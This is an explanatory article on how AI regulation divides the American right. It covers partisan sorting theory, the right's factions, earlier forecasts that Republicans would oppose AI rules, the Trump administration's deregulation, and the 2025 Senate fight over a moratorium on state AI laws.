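# Republican and populist-right concern about AI, and what it shows about partisan sorting

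## Partisan sorting and the factions of the American right

Republicans in the United States disagree about how government should treat artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump's administration wants companies to build the technology quickly and under few rules. A number of Republican senators, governors and state attorneys general want limits on it, as do some conservative broadcasters and religious leaders. The disagreement has drawn attention outside the party because, from 2023 on, many people who worked on the dangers of AI had expected Republicans to unite against regulation. In August 2026, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reported alliances across party lines, fights inside both parties, and no clear platform on AI from either party ahead of that autumn's elections.

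Whether this counts against the expectation depends on what "splitting by party" means. Political scientists call this process partisan sorting, a fairly exact term, and it is easy to confuse with polarization or with ordinary disagreement between parties.

### Sorting, polarization and the party gap

Partisan sorting occurs when people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party. Polarization is the movement of opinion toward the extremes, and it can happen with or without sorting. In *The Partisan Sort*, the political scientist Matthew Levendusky (2009) argued that the United States has experienced a great deal of sorting and much less polarization. In the 1970s both major parties had strong liberal and conservative wings. Liberals now overwhelmingly identify as Democrats and conservatives as Republicans, but only a small minority of voters became more extreme during this change.

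For example, suppose there are 100 voters, 50 in each party, and 50 of the 100 favor regulating AI. At first, 25 of the supporters belong to each party. Some years later, 45 are Democrats and 5 are Republicans. A pollster who publishes only the total will report no change, but the party gap (the share of Democrats holding a view minus the share of Republicans holding it) has grown from 0 to 80 percentage points. The last row of the table shows a different case, in which support for regulation rises in both parties.

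| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | All voters in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
| After sorting | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 80 points |
| After a general shift instead | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 of 100 | 0 points |

The second row could arise without anyone holding a stronger opinion than before. Twenty Republicans may have dropped their support while twenty Democrats became supporters, or the same number of people may have switched parties and kept their views.

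Polarization and sorting can each happen without the other. Morris Fiorina illustrates this in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with 100 Democrats (70 liberals, 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (30 liberals, 70 conservatives) and 100 moderate independents. In pure polarization, every moderate picks a side and a party in the same proportions, so the center disappears, but 30 percent of each party still belongs to its minority wing. In pure sorting, the liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats switch parties, so each party becomes uniform while the 100 moderates stay where they were. Fiorina thinks pure sorting is roughly what happened to the American public. The Hoover Institution's *Once More Unto the Breach*, a later restatement of his case, finds little change over half a century in voters' ideology or issue positions taken as a whole.

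Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a direct reply to Fiorina, disputes the distinction between sorting and polarization. It argues that they are two sides of one phenomenon, since Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted. The two may have increased together, which Fiorina allows can happen, but that does not make them the same thing. A wide party gap on AI would show that voters had sorted, but other evidence would be needed to show that they had become extreme.

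Disagreement between the parties at a given moment is also different from sorting, which is a change over time. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans favor an AI law. The parties differ by 20 points, though majorities of both favor the law. A single poll can't show whether that gap is growing, shrinking or stable, so pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly.

A gap between the parties can grow because of changes in either one. In Fiorina's examples, the gap on gun control grew because Republicans became more supportive of gun rights while Democrats barely changed. The gap on same-sex marriage grew because both parties became more accepting but Democrats went further. So a growing party gap on AI would not by itself show that Republicans had turned against regulation, because the change might have come entirely from Democrats.

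### Elite cues, and why voters lag behind politicians

Most people have no settled view on most policy questions, and they borrow one. An elite cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media that shows its voters which position is theirs. In *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters*, Levendusky (2010) explains how these cues produce sorting. When the parties are far apart and each is united, voters who look to politicians to make sense of an issue can easily see which view belongs to their party, and more of them adopt it. Voters have trouble identifying their party's position when each party contains both views. Levendusky's example is abortion in the early 1970s, when both parties had many members on each side.

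He tested the idea in November 2007 on 1,763 people who identified with a party or leaned toward one. They gave opinions on five fairly obscure issues, including coastal drilling, electricity deregulation and whether air traffic controllers should remain federal employees. One group saw only a short description of each issue. A second also saw a chart of members of Congress in which the parties were moderate and overlapped. A third saw a chart in which the parties were far apart and each was united. Each party took the same side in both charts, so only the clarity of the cue varied.

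Of those who saw the divided Congress, 49 percent thought the parties' positions "very different", compared with 24 percent of those who saw the overlapping one. The first group was also four to five percent more likely to take their party's position, and 31 percent more likely, in relative terms, to take it on two issues at once. Levendusky calls the effects small, but he made the charts deliberately subtle and expects real parties to have more influence because they announce their positions loudly and often. He also chose obscure issues because elites have much of their influence early in the life of an issue, before people have made up their minds, which is relevant to AI.

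The people who saw the overlapping parties behaved almost exactly like those who saw no chart. A divided party may still give its voters a weak cue, because Levendusky counted people as following their party only if they *strongly* favored or opposed a policy, and so would have missed voters who moved only mildly toward their party. The two charts also differed in both the distance between the parties and the unity within each, and he says his sample was too small to separate the two effects.

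That second limitation matters a good deal for AI because Republicans are more divided on the issue than Democrats. In 2025 Congress considered and rejected a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Democrats opposed it uniformly while Republican views varied widely, according to a later analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Republican voters in that position get a clear signal about where Democrats stand and a mixed one about their own party. Levendusky's experiment doesn't show how such voters respond. They might wait for their own party to settle on a position, or they might take the opposite position to Democrats.

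Politicians and voters also sort at different speeds, so one has to measure them separately. Fiorina generalizes from the research that the political class sorts first and the attentive public follows, that people more involved in politics are better sorted, and that ordinary partisans remain far less sorted than the people who represent them. By "political class" he means those who give money, work in campaigns and argue about politics online. In an interview with GZERO Media, he put this group at roughly 15 percent of the country.

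Abortion again shows the size of the lag. Delegates to the parties' national conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but it took nearly two decades for Democratic and Republican voters to line up behind them. Even then they did so loosely. A long-running survey asks whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances. By 2012 the average Democrat said yes to about 4.5 of them and the average Republican to about 3.5, a difference of one. Judging from the party platforms, Fiorina reckons that most Democratic delegates would have said yes to all six and most Republican delegates to none. (The delegates' answers are his inference; nobody put the question to them.)

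Republican voters' support for AI regulation is weak evidence that the issue will never sort by party, since voters took many years to follow party leaders on abortion. Officials' opinions don't establish what voters think, either. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local policymakers supported government regulation of AI significantly less than Democratic ones did. They were also less supportive of specific measures, such as bias audits for hiring software and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. Some sorting among officials was therefore visible by 2023. The surveys don't show whether Republican voters shared the officials' reluctance, or whether the officials remained reluctant afterward.

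### What the groups on the right want

Three terms recur in the argument among Republicans. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or irreversible loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. A politician can be furious about AI harming children or eliminating jobs without believing in catastrophic risk. Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state law on the same subject, such as an act of Congress voiding a state's rules on chatbots. People may oppose preemption because they want AI regulated or because they want Washington to leave the states alone.

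The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, from August 2026, describes three camps on the right: skeptics, techno-optimists and a large, loosely committed middle. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, lists four coalitions competing for the president's attention. Combined, the two accounts give five groups worth distinguishing.

The tech right consists of the investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast with few rules. Its best-known figures are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar". They favor preemption and heavy investment in data centers, and many of them think any delay helps China. Andreessen's firm also backed a $100 million political committee that campaigns against strict AI safeguards.

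The populist right sees politics as a conflict between ordinary people and powerful elites, which in the AI debate are mainly technology companies. It wants to protect workers' jobs and curb the companies' power. Its most prominent voices on AI are Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now a broadcaster, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Its feud with the tech right extends beyond AI. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* recounts that Bannon and Musk were already fighting over visas for skilled foreign workers at the end of 2024.

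Religious conservatives want technology to serve the family and human dignity. In *A Future for the Family*, Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025) set out ten principles to that end. They oppose AI sexual companions, for instance, and prefer machines that improve workers' skills to machines that replace workers. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed the statement, as did the presidents of the Heritage Foundation and the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary. The signatories say that conservatives should welcome innovation, and they do not call for a halt to it. Most of the ten principles concern technology in general rather than AI specifically.

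Free-market conservatives want one light national standard in place of many state laws. In January 2026 a coalition of such groups asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it worked out a lasting framework. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) defends preemption as a well-established tool that Congress has used in other sectors. Americans for Prosperity, another group in the coalition, published the same letter as *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), and its signatories include the Abundance Institute and the Alliance for the Future. These groups agree with the tech right on preemption, though a general dislike of regulation would be enough to explain their position without any special enthusiasm for AI.

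China hawks want to keep advanced American chips, and the AI that runs on them, from China. This sets some hawks who are otherwise friendly to the industry against Sacks, the White House AI czar, and the chipmaker Nvidia, who favor selling to Chinese customers. The hawks' main bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would restrict such sales. American Compass, a conservative economic policy group that backs the bill, noted that it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Lawfare, a Republican chairman led the effort and Sacks criticized it. That same month, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that most Republicans were avoiding public criticism of the president's decision to allow sales, while unease grew in private. Republican officials' public statements are therefore an imperfect guide even to their own views.

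The groups overlap. Hawley is a populist who has also introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. Vice President JD Vance told technology founders and investors that he was "a proud member of both tribes", the techno-optimists and the populists, and that people overstated the tension between them (Vance, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, 2025). In the same speech, he blamed globalization and cheap labor for both groups' grievances.

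Tim Estes, who has a stake in the issue because he runs a company that makes AI products for children's safety, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national-security groups together make up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of *elected* Republicans in its middle camp, which is pro-business, knows little about AI and usually sides with the techno-optimists. Both could be true, since one claim is about voters and the other is about officeholders.

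## The prediction that Republicans would unite against AI regulation

The prediction that Republicans would unite against AI regulation developed mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that ranks AI among the world's most serious problems. Many of the forecasters wrote "polarization" when they meant partisan sorting, and they seldom gave probabilities or deadlines.

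### How the forecast developed

In the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old, Jacob Stern wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI had remained "strikingly nonpartisan" (reprinted in Jonathan Low, *Why Public Disputes About AI Have Been Mostly Non-Partisan. So Far*, 2023). Elon Musk was calling for regulation, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, agreed with a left-wing Biden appointee that AI was a priority. The political scientist Lilliana Mason told Stern that issues become political mainly because of what leaders say about them, and leaders had so far said little about AI. Stern suspected that this would change because the American political system "excels at polarizing even the most anodyne issues", but he did not predict which side each party would take.

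*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of meetings in 2023, similarly reports that Congress had no "cached takes" (ready-made opinions) on AI policy and leaves open how long that would last. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post from the months after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its first users, said that the public's beliefs about catastrophic risk were weak and did not follow existing political lines. It warned against repeating the climate debate but didn't name a party that would turn hostile.

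By the end of 2024, forecasters were naming the parties. The clearest forecast is a reader's comment under a second LessWrong post by the same writer, *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Assuming that AI kept improving, the commenter predicted that over "the next several years" between 10 and 50 percent of the public would want to ban AI at any cost. The commenter also predicted that the bipartisan consensus would collapse, with Republicans becoming "AI accelerationists", people who want the technology to advance as fast as possible, and Democrats moving toward the safety camp. The commenter thought a weak or absent public backlash was unlikely.

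The post's writer replied that these outcomes sounded "quite plausible". The writer added that liberals already did most of the talking about biased algorithms and faked videos, and would probably take up job losses too, since conservatives were somewhat more attached to free markets.

*Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, an Effective Altruism Forum post published between Trump's election and his inauguration, was more cautious. It said Republicans would probably avoid rules that limited AI companies or placed requirements on them. But it also said the presidency was likely to be unpredictable, and that several people around Trump, including Musk, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Tulsi Gabbard, had voiced worries about where AI might lead. Republicans had not settled their position on most AI safety questions, and catastrophic risk was not yet heavily partisan.

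*AI Politics Polarization and Chaos*, another LessWrong post, makes a much bolder forecast based on economic interest. It argues that AI would benefit business owners and blue-collar workers, who lean right, and threaten educated professionals, who lean left. The issue would therefore fit the existing political divide almost perfectly, and anyone who wanted to slow AI should expect that "the right will be against you". The post begins with the caveat that most futurology is wrong. Its argument depends on blue-collar workers welcoming AI for cheap medical and legal help, but the populist right expects AI to take those workers' jobs.

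In October 2025 the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier described a partisan split they thought had already begun. Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) quotes them as saying that Republicans, following the Trump administration, "cast doubt on any regulation of the AI industry", while Democrats emphasized consumer protection and resisted the concentration of corporate power. They thought this reflected the parties' historical positions on technology. Trump had been in office for nine months by then, so their account is weaker evidence than the 2024 comment that anyone foresaw the split.

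### The argument, premise by premise

Few of the forecasters set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it runs as follows.

1. Once an issue matters to many voters, the parties take sides on it.
2. The party that moves second takes the side opposite the first.
3. President Joe Biden's administration took up AI safety, which marked the cause as Democratic.
4. Business money and a dislike of regulation pull Republicans toward the AI companies.

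The claims about voters' attention and about moving second imply only that the parties will split. To predict that Republicans would oppose regulation, the forecasters also had to rely on Biden's record and the influence of business.

An issue's salience is the importance voters attach to it. While salience is low, specialists and congressional committees can settle a question in technical terms. Gun control was largely a matter of crime prevention and public safety until 1977, when activists shifted the National Rifle Association's focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. Gun control then became a question of party identity.

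The best evidence on the early politics of AI comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), which surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. It finds broad support in both parties, even for regulation, and attributes this to the newness of the subject. Legislators had no party cues to follow and no settled coalitions to join, so a bill's sponsors could attach AI to whichever area of policy was least contentious.

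That became harder as AI got tied to issues on which one party had an established position, as lobbyists coordinated better, and as legislators moved from mild measures to binding ones. On this account, rising attention is only part of the explanation. Which existing dispute AI gets tied to and how strong the proposed rules are also matter. The survey is limited because only about 2 percent of the legislators emailed took part, and because it was done before ChatGPT made AI a national topic.

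The forecast is also hard to refute, because a forecaster can answer any evidence of Republican dissent by saying that AI is not yet important enough to voters. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites polling in which 7 percent of voters called immigration their top issue and AI did not register. Asked which party they agreed with on AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats and 23 percent the Republicans, so neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. One LessWrong contributor has set a deadline, predicting that AI safety will be partisan by 2028.

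In early 2020, a contributor to these forums had already suggested that if Democrats had nominated Andrew Yang, Trump might have taken the contrary position on AI and brought his voters with him. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the technology company AE Studio, made a similar argument about the 2024 election. He had just spent a week in Washington with Republican members of Congress and their staff, and found them open to the subject and very worried about human extinction. He feared that if Kamala Harris won, Republicans would turn against AI safety as "a partisan thing". If Trump won, he saw a good chance that the administration would lead on the issue and that Republicans would "fall in line", much as they might have embraced Covid vaccines if Trump had been re-elected in 2020.

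The same premise, that the parties will take opposite sides, could have produced a Republican Party that favored AI safety, because each party's side would depend on who took a position first. The premise also doesn't always hold, since the parties sometimes move together. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, had broad support in both parties when *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* appeared.

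Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, a newsletter essay from just after the 2024 election, blames the Biden administration for attaching nearly every progressive priority to AI. Its main example is a voluntary guide to managing AI risk, published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guide discusses systemic bias at length and advises developers to consult environmental groups, among many others, before releasing a product. The essay argues that this approach had "polarized a huge swath of Republicans against AI safety", so strongly that some wanted to close the government's AI Safety Institute.

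Republican complaints from the period partly support this. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* found them mostly unspecific, or else concerned with discrimination and bias. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, called the agency's safety standards a "woke" plan to control speech. He was objecting to what Democrats had bundled with AI safety. His objection gives little indication of whether Republicans would oppose testing a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon.

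Advocates later disagreed about how much damage Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had done. Some believed it had created lasting Republican opposition. Others thought Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden supported, and that congressional staff were waiting for Trump to take a position. His repeal of the order is consistent with both views. The worry about partisan labels has persisted, and *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a more recent LessWrong post, describes AI safety as beginning to look "left-coded".

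In 2023 Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told Stern he feared that the AI industry would respond to bipartisan regulation by giving large sums to one party. By October 2025, Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* described large technology companies as continuing to realign toward the Republican Party.

AI companies can fund both parties, which makes both reluctant to regulate. In 2026, a reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted members of Congress by their attitude to AI, and several Democrats' aides objected to their bosses being listed as "critical". A Brookings Institution scholar cited the industry's campaign spending as one reason for such caution (NOTUS, *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*). Faster, Please!'s *The Political Economy of AI* doubts that the companies' alliance with the right will last,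 because much of it came from frustration with the left. It adds that a wave of job losses would let Democrats blame the administration's light-touch approach to AI.

Dislike of regulation is a steadier reason for Republicans to oppose AI rules, since it doesn't depend on whom the industry supports. In a message to NOTUS about AI, Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better."

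### Contrary views

Some observers thought nobody could foresee which way the parties would go. Stern listed reasons for almost every arrangement. Republicans might oppose AI because it threatens the existing social order or because they distrust scientists, or they might support it because they dislike regulation. Democrats, who worry more about long-term threats, might resist AI as a danger to humanity or back it out of respect for science. Both parties might refuse to regulate for fear of China. Saunders later gave a more structured reason for doubt in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. He argues that by 2024 the main divide between the parties was between cosmopolitans and populists, and education best predicted which side a voter was on. AI, he says, cuts across that divide. If he is right, the premises about Biden and business describe an older kind of party conflict.

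Others expected concern to stay bipartisan. Deborah Raji, an expert on AI bias at the Mozilla Foundation, told Stern that the parties had different motives but that both had reasons "to keep the tech industry in check". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, claimed there was a consensus in *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks*, but acknowledged that none of the bipartisan bills in Congress looked close to passing. A December 2025 column in HeraldNet argued that AI divided both parties internally. It contrasted Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a fierce Republican skeptic of AI, with leading Democrats who hoped to attract AI investment to their states.

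Hyperdimensional argued that Republicans were "far better positioned" than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. The essay reasoned that Trump could read polls and that Musk had almost certainly explained the dangers to him. Trump's daughter Ivanka had promoted *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the approach of superhuman AI. The essay presented this as an opportunity and explicitly declined to call it a prediction. It also said the administration would likely be skeptical of regulation in general. The essay expressed hope for research on dangerous AI and partnerships with the companies, both of which Republicans could have provided while uniting against regulation.

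A few people doubted that a split would be so bad. A party that adopts a cause brings legislators, officials and donors with it, whereas politicians can easily ignore a cause that everyone mildly supports. A LessWrong comment titled *climate change issue worked out with polarization involved* dismisses the usual comparison with climate change as "a pretty low-quality argument" and denies that partisanship has much affected the results of climate policy. This view is about how much harm partisan sorting would do, not how likely it is. It explains why some forecasters could expect the parties to divide without despairing. *AI Politics Polarization and Chaos*, for example, suggested that safety advocates might ally with the left early.

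### Three versions of the prediction

The forecasters used "Republicans" and "the right" to mean sometimes elected officials, sometimes the party in government and sometimes voters. The prediction therefore has at least three versions, and different evidence would count against each.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every Republican official opposes AI regulation | Republican officials sponsor, sign or vote for binding limits on AI companies |
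| Dominant | The party's governing line opposes AI regulation | A Republican president signs, or most Republicans in Congress vote for, binding limits that the companies oppose |
| Mass | Republican voters become less worried about AI than Democrats | Repeated polls with the same question find no party gap, or find Republicans more worried |

The uniform version of the prediction is the easiest to refute, since a few sincere dissenters are enough. NOTUS classified 256 members of Congress, 118 of them Republicans, by their public statements and the bills they had proposed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15 percent, or at most 17 people, were critical. The reporter calls the method subjective, and being positive about AI is not quite the same as opposing rules for it. No Republican she spoke to opposed all regulation.

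Probably few forecasters believed the uniform version literally, though some wrote as if they did. A contributor to the discussion of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* complained about this habit of treating the right as "a uniform bloc" and named Hawley, DeSantis, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene as counterexamples. These four refute the uniform version but not the dominant version, because a senator can repeatedly denounce AI companies without changing what the party does in power.

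The dominant version of the prediction should be tested against what a Republican president signs, what the party's leaders bring to a vote and how most of its members then vote. A law's content matters more than its label, so a light federal standard that voids stricter state laws would fit the prediction well, even though it is a regulation on paper. Republican votes against the moratorium in 2025 are evidence against a united party, but weaker evidence of a new governing line. NOTUS suggests that criticism of the proposal had left Republican senators almost no choice, and rejecting it only preserved the states' power to act, without placing any limit on a company.

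High overall support for regulation cannot refute the mass version of the prediction, which is about the gap between the parties. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. The essay also argues that Trump's actions had "clarified the ideological alignments" on AI among political factions, which would support the dominant version of the prediction even though most voters wanted something else.

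Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which found no significant link between people's party and whether they thought AI governance was important. Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans. For voters, the prediction therefore implies that a party gap on governance will open and that Republicans will become the more enthusiastic party about the technology. More recent research suggests that voters could move that way. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. The researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit this. Their warning doesn't establish that the parties' voters differ in how much they worry about AI, which pollsters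 have to measure directly.

All three versions also need separate tests for regulation and for belief in catastrophic risk, because the original forecasts often combined the two. A Republican who believes that AI could kill everyone but votes against every AI bill would contradict a forecast about belief and confirm one about regulation. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to collect and score statements about AI by members of Congress. It found no obvious partisan split in awareness of AGI, and a split over existential risk only "at the tails", among the members with the most pronounced views. It found no substantial statements from 151 members.

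## The Trump administration's deregulation and the fight over state AI laws

The best evidence for the prediction is what Republicans have done with the presidency. Since January 2025 Donald Trump has repealed his predecessor's main order on AI safety, and his officials have urged other governments to regulate the industry lightly. The administration has also tried several times to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws, but Congress has never agreed. The Senate rejected one version by 99 votes to 1, though some of the 99 had wanted the measure to pass, so the vote does not prove that Republicans oppose the president on AI.

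### The administration's policy

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order instructing officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within six months.

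Vice President Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised other governments to be suspicious when an established company asks for safety rules, because the company may want to keep out competitors. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

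The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its roughly ninety measures would speed the building of data centers, remove rules or promote exports of American AI. The plan also recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund projects there. But it called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for government testing of how much frontier AI could help people plan cyberattacks or build weapons. The administration therefore took some of the dangers seriously, though it did not propose requiring the companies building the models to reduce them.

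Someone who predicted in 2024 that the Republican Party's governing position would be to oppose AI regulation could fairly say that the next year matched their forecast. However, party delegates or the executive branch took all of these actions, and none required Republican members of Congress to vote.

### David Sacks's case against safety rules

Sacks, who helped write the Action Plan as White House AI czar, made the administration's fullest case against safety regulation. He argued first that Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones and are not bound by American law. A rule that delays American companies by six months may therefore not delay a dangerous capability at all, but it raises the chance that a Chinese company will get there first and that the rest of the world will build on Chinese chips and models. On this view, a safety rule has to be judged by its effect on AI worldwide,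 and a rule that looks prudent inside the United States can leave everyone less safe.

Sacks made a different argument, that state laws protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If fifty states each write their own rules, a company that sells nationally has to satisfy all of them, and startups can't afford the lawyers that Google can. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of deliberately using fear to bring about what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies gain control of the rules and use them against smaller rivals.

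Sacks also thought the "doomers", a dismissive label for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, had been wrong to expect one model to start improving itself and leave all the others behind. In August 2025 he pointed out that the leading models were close in performance and kept overtaking one another, which he took as a sign that no single company or machine would end up in control. He worried more that governments would use AI, and rules about AI, to censor and monitor people.

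The China argument is strongest against a pause in American development or a slow licensing system. It has little to do with a Utah law on how chatbots talk to children, which would not delay work on frontier AI. The objection to fifty different state rulebooks doesn't apply to a single national one, even a strict one. Competition between several companies with similarly capable models makes it less likely that one will dominate, but it doesn't make any of their models harder to misuse or easier to control.

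Sacks also argued, against the China hawks who opposed him on chip sales, that selling keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology and denies a market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Both sides are Republicans who disagree about how to beat China.

### The industry's money

Business money, which some forecasters had expected to pull Republicans toward the AI companies, mostly arrived after the biggest fight over state laws. On August 26, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote of July 1, a group that included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These two would target politicians skeptical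 of AI in the 2026 midterms. The timing suggests that the donors were responding to their defeat in the Senate.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending for The Intercept and found the super PACs changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. As Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the analysis, the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They were Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, and Public First, which favors safeguards. About 42 percent of the total, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress as a Democrat. He lost his primary and said afterward that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

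The most expensive contest of the primaries was a fight among Democrats, which doesn't fit well with the idea that money would sort the parties by tying the industry to one of them. The companies' allies seem to have wanted to frighten legislators in general, and an ambitious Republican could learn the same lesson from Bores's defeat as a Democrat.

The threat may be weaker after November. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, with $34 million still in hand. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the AI industry's biggest bet of the general election failed in that state and that most of the Republicans its super PACs backed lost. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million. They won the races that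 were never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

Not all of these results reflect voters' views on AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in a year like that most Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The evidence of public anger is better for data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to them with influencing several important races.

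### The moratorium in the budget bill

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, and some technology executives welcomed it, Virginia Business reported. House Republicans then put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that carried most of Trump's domestic program. Their text barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other product.

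Including the moratorium in that budget bill made it easier to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could enact the moratorium without Democratic votes. Members who disliked it would also have to vote against the president's whole program to stop it, unless they could first get it removed from the bill.

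The bill's size also hid the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted voting for the bill without knowing the provision was there, and said she would otherwise have voted no. The House had passed the bill 215 to 214, so her vote alone would have defeated it. Woolf found that most of the opposition formed only after the House had voted. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, heard about the moratorium around the end of June and realized it would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so she could not have done anything about it until 2027.

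Under the Byrd rule, every provision in a reconciliation bill must concern the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state laws does not meet that test, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States would have to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of new funding from a program that pays for broadband networks. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, accepted this version on the weekend of June 21. ML Strategies (2025), a lobbying firm following the bill, noted that several Republican senators still opposed the moratorium, the risk to their states' broadband funds, or both. Hawley promised an amendment to remove the moratorium.

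### The five-year compromise

Cruz next tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. The amendment they agreed on, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five. It would have bound only states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. If one of those states enforced its AI laws anyway, federal officials could have taken back its grant money, and the text did not clearly limit this to money from the new fund.

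The amendment also exempted some kinds of state law, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. These were the subjects Blackburn cared about most. But the exemption covered only "generally applicable" laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law written specifically for chatbots might not be generally applicable, and a company could argue in court that almost any law burdened it unduly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the second objection in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, predicting that social media companies would call every attempt to restrain them an undue burden.

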